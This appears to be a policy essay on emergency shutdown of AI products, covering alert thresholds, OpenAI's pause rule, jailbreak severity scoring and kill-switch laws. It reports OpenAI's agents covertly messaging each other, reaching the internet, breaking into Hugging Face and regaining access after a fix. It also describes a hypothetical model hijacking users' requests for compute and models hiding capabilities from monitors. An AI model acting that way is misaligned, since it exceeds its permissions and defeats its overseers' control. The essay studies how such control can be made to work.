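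Insiders can misuse restrictions too. A resentful employee could close the shop's chat on the busiest day of the year, but everyone would notice and the log would show who did it. Quiet restrictions on what a product may discuss are more worrying. Examples include the instruction that once kept Grok from criticising Elon Musk and Donald Trump over misinformation, and any block on a person's name. One employee may need to impose such a block quickly, but a second should review it within a day.

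Requiring a second approver helps only if the software enforces the requirement. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompts in May 2025, but someone got around it.

### Surveys and drills

In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59% didn't know and only 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

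These figures describe what respondents believe. An auditor or privacy officer may not know about a switch that an engineer could use in a minute, so the 56% probably overstates how many organisations lack one. Respondents who said they could stop a system quickly may also be overconfident. According to ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, so at least 20% said they could stop a system within an hour without having such a process.

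Companies publish little about drills on AI products. In a rare published measurement, OpenAI reported that stopping a research job takes up to 35 seconds, not including the time people take to decide to stop it.

A drill should measure the whole delay. At the furniture shop, a manager could plant a fake fault in a test copy of the assistant without warning the staff, then record when someone notices, when someone decides to act, and when the tool stops working. Separate drills are worth running at night, while the switch's owner is away, and with the normal login disabled. Staff should also practise restoring the service, because people will be reluctant to use a switch that they are afraid to reverse.

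### Monitoring and the cost of delay

Suppose a product sends 500 harmful responses a minute. Staff take 60 minutes to detect the fault and 30 minutes to decide what to do, and the switch takes 5 minutes to work. The total delay is 95 minutes, during which users receive 47,500 harmful responses. The company could try to shorten any part of it:

| Improvement | Minutes saved | Harmful responses avoided |
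|---|---|---|
| Make the switch ten times faster | 4.5 | 2,250 |
| Halve the time to decide | 15 | 7,500 |
| Let the person on duty decide in 5 minutes | 25 | 12,500 |
| Halve the time to detect the fault | 30 | 15,000 |

A minute saved is worth the same in every row, but detection has the most minutes to save in this example. The proportions differ in other incidents. In Cloudflare's outage of December 5, detection took only three of the 25 minutes, so a better alarm could have saved at most three minutes. A company should time its own incidents and drills before it spends money on a faster switch.

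The table also shows that if restrictions needed a second approval that took ten minutes to obtain, another 5,000 people would receive a harmful response, more than twice as many as the faster switch protected.

How quickly an automatic limit detects a failure depends on what it measures. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented incident in which a model begins to give irrelevant answers to about 15% of requests in the middle of the night. An automatic limit cuts off most customers when 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, but people see only about a tenth of the bad answers because the rest go to other software. If the limit counts complaints as a share of all responses, complaints can't exceed 1.5% at first, even if everyone who sees a bad answer reports it. The limit would trip only when 30% of answers were bad, about an hour later. Counting complaints as a share of the answers that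 people saw would trip it almost immediately.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they had been leaving each other messages in an internal software store, which they also used to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the store crashed in early July, the leaders who handled the incident didn't know about the message board. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, about a week after they entered Hugging Face's systems. More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and that alert, and a better switch could not have shortened that delay.

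More alerts won't necessarily help. If most are false, staff start to assume the next one is too. Security teams call this alert fatigue. O'Brien and colleagues suggest grading alerts from gentle to "code red", with a low threshold for mild responses such as extra filtering and a high threshold for shutdown.

### How likely an alert has to be

Staff usually have to decide before they know whether an alert is real. Let *p* be the chance that it is. Let *C* be the cost of a needless pause, and *H* the harm that a justified pause avoids, after subtracting the disruption it causes. Pausing gains *H* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average if

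*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%. Of ten alerts at that probability, nine lead to needless pauses, with a total loss of 9*C*, and the tenth leads to a pause that avoids harm of 9*C*. Pausing is the better choice at any higher probability, even if most pauses turn out to be needless. Managers who judge each pause by whether the alert was real will therefore teach their staff to wait too long.

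A gentler control lowers the threshold in the formula. If the product can hold an agent's task and resume it later, a needless pause may cost only a fifth as much as a needless cancellation. *H* is then 45 times the cost of a needless pause, and the threshold falls to about 2%.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly during an incident, but past alerts give a rough estimate. If three of the last 40 alerts of a certain kind were real, the chance that the next one is real is about 7.5%. At that level the shop should hold the agent's tasks while someone investigates, but not cancel them. The estimate is least reliable for new kinds of fault, which have no history. It is also of little use for very rare disasters, where a small error in *p* can reverse the decision.

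### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that makes pausing the default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that continuously examine a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

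People who want to continue therefore have to prove their case. This suits tired staff at night, because uncertainty leads to a pause. It also fits the calculation, because the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, where *H* is very large.

The two half-hours and the 35-second stop add up to about an hour. In that time, a product that sent 500 harmful responses a minute would send about 30,000, so the rule would be too slow for many consumer products. It would have been fast enough for the incident that led to it, because OpenAI tested its current monitors on the records and found that they would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

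OpenAI announced the rule for its own research. The monitoring covers training runs and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) likewise describes staff pausing "the training run or evaluation". On August 7, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of its Astra model with tools. The literal wording includes customers' use, but Astra wasn't yet on sale.

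OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a different arrangement for customers, in which classifiers automatically stop a task that looks unauthorised, much faster than staff could. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to resume the task. A task that another company runs through OpenAI's programming interface just stops, which could leave a refund, for example, half finished.

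These controls act on one task at a time. OpenAI has not promised in any of these posts to pause a whole public product if staff can't disprove an alert within 30 minutes.

### Whether shutdown should be automatic

OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training already stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

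The main argument for automatic shutdown is speed. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, or more than $7 million a minute. At that rate, giving staff 30 minutes to investigate would have cost over $200 million. O'Brien and colleagues also favour automation where harm is irreversible, as when a model is about to send instructions for a new pathogen. Automatic controls also work at all hours, and they avoid relying on staff who may hesitate for fear of annoying a manager.

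But an automatic control will also act on false alarms, and a false shutdown of a widely used model could interrupt hospitals and emergency services. If attackers learn what triggers the control, they can shut down the product by faking the signs of an attack. The monitor may also miss a real threat. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune mentions research by Anthropic and others showing that this reasoning isn't always an accurate account of the model's motives.

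It makes sense to automate narrow controls that staff can easily reverse, such as holding one agent's task or capping refunds, and to leave a full shutdown to the person on duty. But if a product can do severe damage faster than anyone can respond, the full shutdown should be automatic too. The operator should then accept some false shutdowns and give essential users a fallback that doesn't depend on the same monitor. If this arrangement would be too disruptive, the product probably shouldn't have so much power.

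### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Some alerts come from outside researchers who have found a jailbreak. The developer then has to decide how urgent the finding is, and the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how far opinions can differ. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
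|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak offers no capability gain, scoring stops and the level is 0. Staff may raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may never lower it. The same asymmetry appears in the rule that one person can restrict a system but two are needed to loosen the restrictions. It prevents a manager from getting an inconvenient score reduced, although someone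 could still give low scores in the first place.

The level depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Now every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate 0.

Measuring severity against other tools is sensible, but it gives a lot of discretion to whoever chooses the comparison. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would presumably rate 0 or close to it, because the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, yet the report led the US government to restrict the model. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee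 that they will act. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of these developers, so he has seen this first-hand. A shared scale would help with disputes over severity only if someone other than the developer could check the scores.

For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". OpenAI's rule instead calls for a pause unless staff can rule out the danger. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for most jailbreak reports, since many are exaggerated and a hasty filter blocks harmless work. But for a possible attack on a power grid, waiting seems too cautious about false alarms. A temporary filter could go live while staff are still checking.

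Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours, and OpenAI has a 24-hour programme for responding to such findings. After the July break-in, Hugging Face began paging someone within minutes of a severe warning, on any day of the week, according to Android Central's *OpenAI helps address a terrible AI security flaw following Hugging Face incident*.

### Execution at five in the morning

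O'Brien and colleagues continue the invented night-time incident to show how these rules might work together. The automatic limit has cut off everyone except a few essential customers, who are still getting irrelevant answers. The security team finds that these answers all concern biology. By 5 a.m., customers have confirmed that they never asked about it, and the team concludes that someone has hacked the system.

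The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further permission, because the risk is high, the problem is widespread and nobody knows the cause. The team also alerts its contacts in government and at the companies that supply its computing power.

The team was wrong about the cause. The model itself had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. The shutdown was still right, because it stopped the harm under either explanation. If the plan had required staff to identify the attacker before shutting the model down, the model would have kept running.

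The essential customers received bad answers for hours because an allowlist exempted them from the automatic limit. An allowlist keeps customers from losing a service, but it also leaves them exposed to the fault. The team should have called the essential customers first and moved them to another system.

### Recovery and the decision to restart

O'Brien and colleagues ask for an "extremely high bar" before a company brings back a model found to be capable of causing a catastrophe. They want extensive tests, ideally with outside auditors, and say the company should retire the model if no reliable fix exists.

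OpenAI's first response in July 2026 shows how a restart can go wrong. After the software store crashed, the security team removed exposed passwords, blocked one of the routes the agents had used to gain extra permissions, and rebuilt the store. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8, the day the team finished the rebuild, agents had regained internet access by another route and set up a new message board. The team had repaired the damage it knew about, but nobody had found out why the agents were looking for ways out.

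The second restart was slower. OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then examined each type of work separately and gave priority to safety research. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28.

An ordinary product needs a shorter version of this. Before the furniture shop turns its refund tool back on, someone who didn't write the repair should check that the original fault no longer occurs and look for other routes to the same harm. The shop can then restore the tool for a few customers at a time. If nobody has found the cause, the shop may still restart the tool with a low cap on refunds, as long as it treats this as an experiment and watches closely.

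Reviewers should also ask afterwards why earlier tests missed the fault and why staff didn't notice it sooner. OpenAI's review led to clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

### Commercial pressure and contracts

The formula for pausing works only if the person deciding counts all the harm. A company bears the full loss from a needless pause, through lost sales and annoyed customers, but its users bear much of the harm if it doesn't pause. Suppose *H* is nine times *C* but the company counts only a third of *H*. Its threshold for pausing rises from 10% to 25%, so it will ignore many alerts that justify a pause, even if no one means to be reckless.

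O'Brien and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, because a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one. They also warn that, long before any incident, these incentives may lead a company not to build good controls at all.

The public evidence is more about training and releases than about products already in use. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. So OpenAI was willing to accept some disadvantage, at least after a very public failure. Anthropic had once pledged to pause in similar circumstances but withdrew the pledge in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead.

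The argument that a pause may let rivals catch up has some force for training, where a pause can last months. It is much weaker for an emergency control on a running product. Switching off a faulty refund tool for an afternoon doesn't give any competitor a lasting lead or make anyone less safe.

Contracts can remove some of the pressure. Many business customers have a guarantee that a service will be available a certain share of the time, and the supplier owes them money if it isn't. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an exception for emergencies, so that a supplier doesn't rush a dangerous model back into service to avoid paying. They also recommend that contracts warn customers that the supplier may restrict the model, require fallbacks in critical uses, and settle refunds in advance. Small subscribers might get credit towards future use, and large companies money for their losses.

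If the exception is too broad, suppliers will call ordinary breakdowns safety measures. It would be fairer to limit it to incidents where staff used a listed switch and logged the reason, and to let customers see the log entry later. A contract also can't prevent the harm an interruption causes. A customer may agree to keep a fallback and never build one, so a supplier whose model supports emergency services should ask to see the fallback working.

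O'Brien and colleagues also suggest borrowing from shipping, where shipowners insure each other through mutual clubs. AI companies could pay into a common fund that covers part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules against free riders. It would also have to cover reasonable false alarms, because otherwise companies would still have a reason to wait for proof of danger before withdrawing a model.

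## Legal duties and shutdown by government order

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and anyone else a product might harm has to rely on the law. A law can make a company build a stop into its product (a duty to build), make it use that stop when something goes wrong (a duty to use), or let officials order the stop themselves (a public power). People call all of these "kill switch" laws, but a company could fulfil a duty to build perfectly and still leave its product running through an emergency. The main instruments in December 2026 are these:

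| Instrument | Kind of rule | Who is bound | What it requires | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Duty to build | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A way to halt the system safely | No, starts December 2, 2027 (August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Duty to use | The same providers | Correcting, withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system that breaks the rules | No, same dates |
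| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Duty to use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Suspending a system that may endanger people | No, same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Public power | Providers of general-purpose models | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model when the European Commission asks | Yes, since August 2, 2026 |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Duty to build | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | A way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Yes, since 2018 |
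| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Mechanisms for deactivating AI systems | Published in 2023, not binding |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Duty to build and public power | Companies with large revenue from very expensive models | Several ways to stop a model or cut off users | No, a bill in the US House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Duty to build | Developers of advanced models | A kill switch | No, bills in both houses of Congress |
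| California executive order of September 18, 2026 | None yet | State agencies | Study of a possible kill switch | Yes, but companies don't have to build anything |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, to design them so that the person overseeing a system can interrupt it. This can be done through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Stopping an agent safely is difficult because a sudden stop can leave a refund half finished.

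Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall also covers customers who already have it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and must tell the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do the job, and an employee who needs a director's approval to stop the system doesn't really have that authority.

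The furniture shop's returns assistant isn't a high-risk system, so these articles don't apply to it. A tool that screens the shop's job applicants would probably be high-risk. If the tool started rejecting applicants from one ethnic group, the shop would have to suspend it without waiting for the provider to agree that it was faulty.

Article 93 covers the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission's demand is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it may accept binding commitments to reduce a risk instead. This procedure is better suited to a model with a lasting defect than to one that is causing harm right now.

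The EU can already order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model, but its requirement that providers build a stop button covers other systems and hasn't taken effect yet. This gap matters little for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, since the provider can refuse requests at the gateway.

### An older rule for trading software

Financial regulators have more experience with compulsory stops. Under EU rules, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders across the trading venues it uses.

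This duty is much easier to check than Article 14's safe state. An inspector can ask the firm to place orders on a test system, trigger the function and count how many are left. A similar rule for a chatbot might require every channel to stop answering within two minutes of the stop being triggered. For an agent, the rule could also require that its access tokens no longer work.

The trading rule also shows that a stop can do little about completed actions. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 on trades that its faulty software had completed. Cancelling the unexecuted orders would have prevented further losses but not recovered any money. The European rule would not have covered Knight, which was an American firm. The comparison with AI is weaker for agents that work across many services. A trading venue keeps a record of each firm's open orders, but no comparable record lists all the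 emails, payments and file changes that an agent has started.

### Guidance and reporting deadlines

US federal law imposes no general duty to build a shutdown mechanism into an AI product. NIST's framework advises organisations to have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and to make clear who is responsible for those mechanisms. This advice is voluntary, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract.

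State laws have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about serious incidents:

| Law | Deadline for reporting | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
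| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules start |

A product that sends 500 harmful responses a minute would send about 2.2 million in 72 hours and 10.8 million in 15 days. Reporting deadlines therefore can't replace an emergency control, but they let regulators see patterns across companies and check whether a company acted sensibly. They also affect how soon officials could use any power to order a stop, because officials can't act on an incident they haven't heard about.

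### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) power over the largest AI companies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text posted by Lieu's office, covers systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A software company that builds a product on someone else's model could therefore qualify if the product earned enough. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial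 use. DHS would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspending a pattern of use is the most demanding because the company must be able to recognise the pattern. For example, the operator of a coding assistant might need to block everyone using it to scan other companies' networks without blocking ordinary programmers.

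When writing the detailed rules, DHS would also have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term that recalls the title of O'Brien and colleagues' paper. The framework would apply when there was credible evidence that an incident might happen. Its measures include slowing the model, limiting access or computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving customers' operations to a backup or an earlier version. That is a good range of options, but DHS would not have to adopt the framework.

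#### What would count as an incident

DHS could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
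- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Under the bill's posted text, the secretary of homeland security must determine that an incident has already occurred, so a dangerous capability alone isn't enough for emergency action. Some descriptions of the bill suggest a looser requirement. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes emergency action against systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* similarly describes orders against systems judged capable of such harm.

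However, three of the four kinds of incident need not hurt anyone. For example, a hidden instruction might make a customer service agent pay a few refunds that nobody requested. The agent would be pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend, so if the model is large enough, this could count as a loss of control under a literal reading of the bill. The company would have to report it within 15 days, and DHS could order a response. The bill's examples of lost control are more serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but they don't limit the definition. The provision that lets DHS update definitions covers which companies and systems fall under the law but doesn't mention incidents, so Congress itself should narrow the definition of loss of control.

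The exclusion of testing causes the opposite problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The test arguably stopped being "structured" once the agents reached another company's systems, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill covers companies that make the technology available to others, so an unreleased model would probably still fall outside it, and DHS might not have been able to issue an order over the incident that prompted the bill.

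The law might not have covered Fable 5 either. Lieu cited the model's hacking abilities as a reason for the law, but the report that led to the model's suspension came from researchers testing its safeguards. No public account describes ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model out of control.

#### How an order would work

An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary consults the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
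2. The secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This can be as narrow as suspending one account or as broad as a shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms to DHS that it has complied.
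4. DHS verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review, and sends Congress a report.
5. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in effect. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails.
6. The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

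The third and fourth steps are well designed because they preserve evidence and require someone outside the company to check that nothing still responds. The appeal is weaker because the official who gave the order is the first to reconsider it, and a court may take far longer to rule than the emergency lasts.

Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from its models, it is about 15% of one day's revenue, so paying could be cheaper than stopping. DHS would also have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. A court order would therefore probably make a very large company comply faster than a fine would, and the bill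 lets DHS ask the attorney general to seek one.

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wanted the bill passed in the remaining weeks of the session. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

### Other American proposals

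Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

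Paul's question is fair if "advanced" has no clear definition. But a duty to build a stop doesn't require anyone to use it on the prescription software, and a hospital would probably want a way to turn off a tool that had started recommending the wrong dose. Deciding who should provide the stop is harder, since the hospital, the software firm and the model's developer each control a different part.

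Feldgoise and colleagues list S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's bill, among recent proposals to require kill switches. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a bill with the same name in the House on September 24, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader law that Senate negotiators were also working on. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. Blocking a release disrupts customers less than stopping a running product, because nobody depends on the model yet, but it does not help with faults that appear only after release, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

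None of these proposals had a clear path to a vote. Members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press in mid-September that nothing would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18 telling the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted laws on AI oversight (MyNewsLA, *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). The order revives parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, including the kill switch (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It doesn't yet require a kill switch, but a panel of experts will consider one along with independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms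 California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom announced the experts five days after signing the order (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

Congress could also limit what states may do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text yet. Lieu accepts that federal rules can displace state ones if Congress sets a reasonable standard, but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.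 For now, a company operating nationwide should plan for New York's 72-hour deadline, since a team that can meet it can also meet a 15-day one.

### The argument for a public power

The case for letting officials order a shutdown rests on three premises:

1. A company may delay stopping a harmful product, because other people bear much of the harm.
2. The harm may spread to people who never chose the product and have no switch of their own.
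3. Officials can order a stop only if someone has built a mechanism that works.

The third premise supports a duty to build emergency controls, but it doesn't by itself justify giving the government power to order a shutdown. Kennedy accepts the premise but would leave the shutdown decision to companies. Anyone arguing that officials should decide also needs the first two premises.

#### Whether companies delay

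The best evidence of delay is that xAI left Grok's photo editing running for days after users began using it to digitally undress women and children. Others acted faster. NEDA took down Tessa within a day of seeing the screenshots, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt after two days of monitoring. Fable 5 is hard to classify as a fast or slow response because accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem.

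Companies do sometimes delay, but there is little evidence that they would in the kind of emergency Lieu's bill describes. I know of no public case in which a developer kept running a model that had killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The Grok case isn't an example, since users asked for harmful pictures and got them. DHS would have struggled to call that a loss of control, and the victims would have needed a different law.

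According to Stanciuc, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September that the industry should slow down, and Elon Musk agreed. Their agreement doesn't show that each would stop alone. A company that would stop only if its rivals did has a reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. This supports the first premise, at least for slow decisions about developing new models. It is weaker evidence about decisions to switch off a faulty product for an afternoon.

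#### Whether a stop would do more harm

The second premise is strongest for agents. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. It could block the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't stop the model. Someone outside OpenAI needed a way to get the model stopped, even if it was only a phone number that a person would answer at night.

But a shutdown also causes harm. When the government suspended Mythos 5, security teams lost a tool they were using to find vulnerabilities. Feldgoise and colleagues add that some interventions may be more feasible than others, politically as well as technically. Officials will often know less than the company about which customers depend on a model, and they may order a broad shutdown because they don't know which narrower one would work.

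H.R. 9917 deals with this only in part. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the general rules, but an emergency order would have to be proportionate only to the incident. Congress could improve the bill by requiring the secretary also to consider what the order would interrupt and to choose the narrowest measure likely to work. The secretary could ask the company for a list of customers such as hospitals and emergency services, which the company should have ready anyway.

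The 15-day reporting deadline further weakens the government's emergency power. If a company takes all 15 days, DHS may not learn of a fast-moving incident until it is over. A short first notice within 24 hours, followed by a fuller report, would suit an emergency power much better. The 15-day deadline is reasonable for the less serious incidents in the bill's definition.

#### Copied weights

In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, his supporters make the good point that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Anthropic stopped Fable 5 in one evening without such a law, but it couldn't follow the milder order it had received because it had no reliable way to check nationality. A company may therefore be able to shut a model down completely but lack the narrower control that an official or its own staff would prefer to use.

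Whatever the law requires, a developer can't recall weights that other people have already copied. Lieu says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, and calls them "a difficult problem" because a company can't fix a model after releasing it onto the internet (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). DHS would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updated the bill's definitions, so it might bring such models under the law later. But an attacker who expects a hosted model to be shut down can keep a copy of an open-weight model ready.

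This is a serious limit, but a public power over hosted models is still worth having, because stopping some harmful systems is useful even when officials can't stop them all. The limit matters more for how officials use the power. Before they issue an order, they should check whether an open model can do the same damage. If it can, shutting down the hosted model hurts its legitimate customers and barely slows the attacker.

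#### Political misuse

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, help a competitor or suppress criticism of itself in a product's answers. Under Lieu's bill, the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, which The Next Web calls "the catch". The objection applies to any administration. A government could also benefit without giving an order, because a company that knows officials can shut down its main product may change the product's answers about those officials.

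H.R. 9917 has some protection against this. The secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. But the secretary would decide alone after the consultation, the report has no deadline, and the bill exempts companies' non-public information from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is necessary because details of an attack can help the next attacker, but without any public reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether an order was justified or political.

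The US government has already used export controls to make a company suspend a model, so refusing to create a formal shutdown power wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic objected to that order but still holds that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. This position is convincing because a company can challenge a published standard much more easily than an unexplained claim about national security, and users can at least find out why their service has disappeared.

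Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a process too, since clear rules would protect it from another sudden suspension. A statute would also need a time limit to be fair to smaller companies that can't survive a long shutdown. For example, an order could expire after seven days unless a judge reviewed the evidence and extended it. DHS could then act at once in an emergency, and a company wouldn't have to wait months for a court to hear its side.
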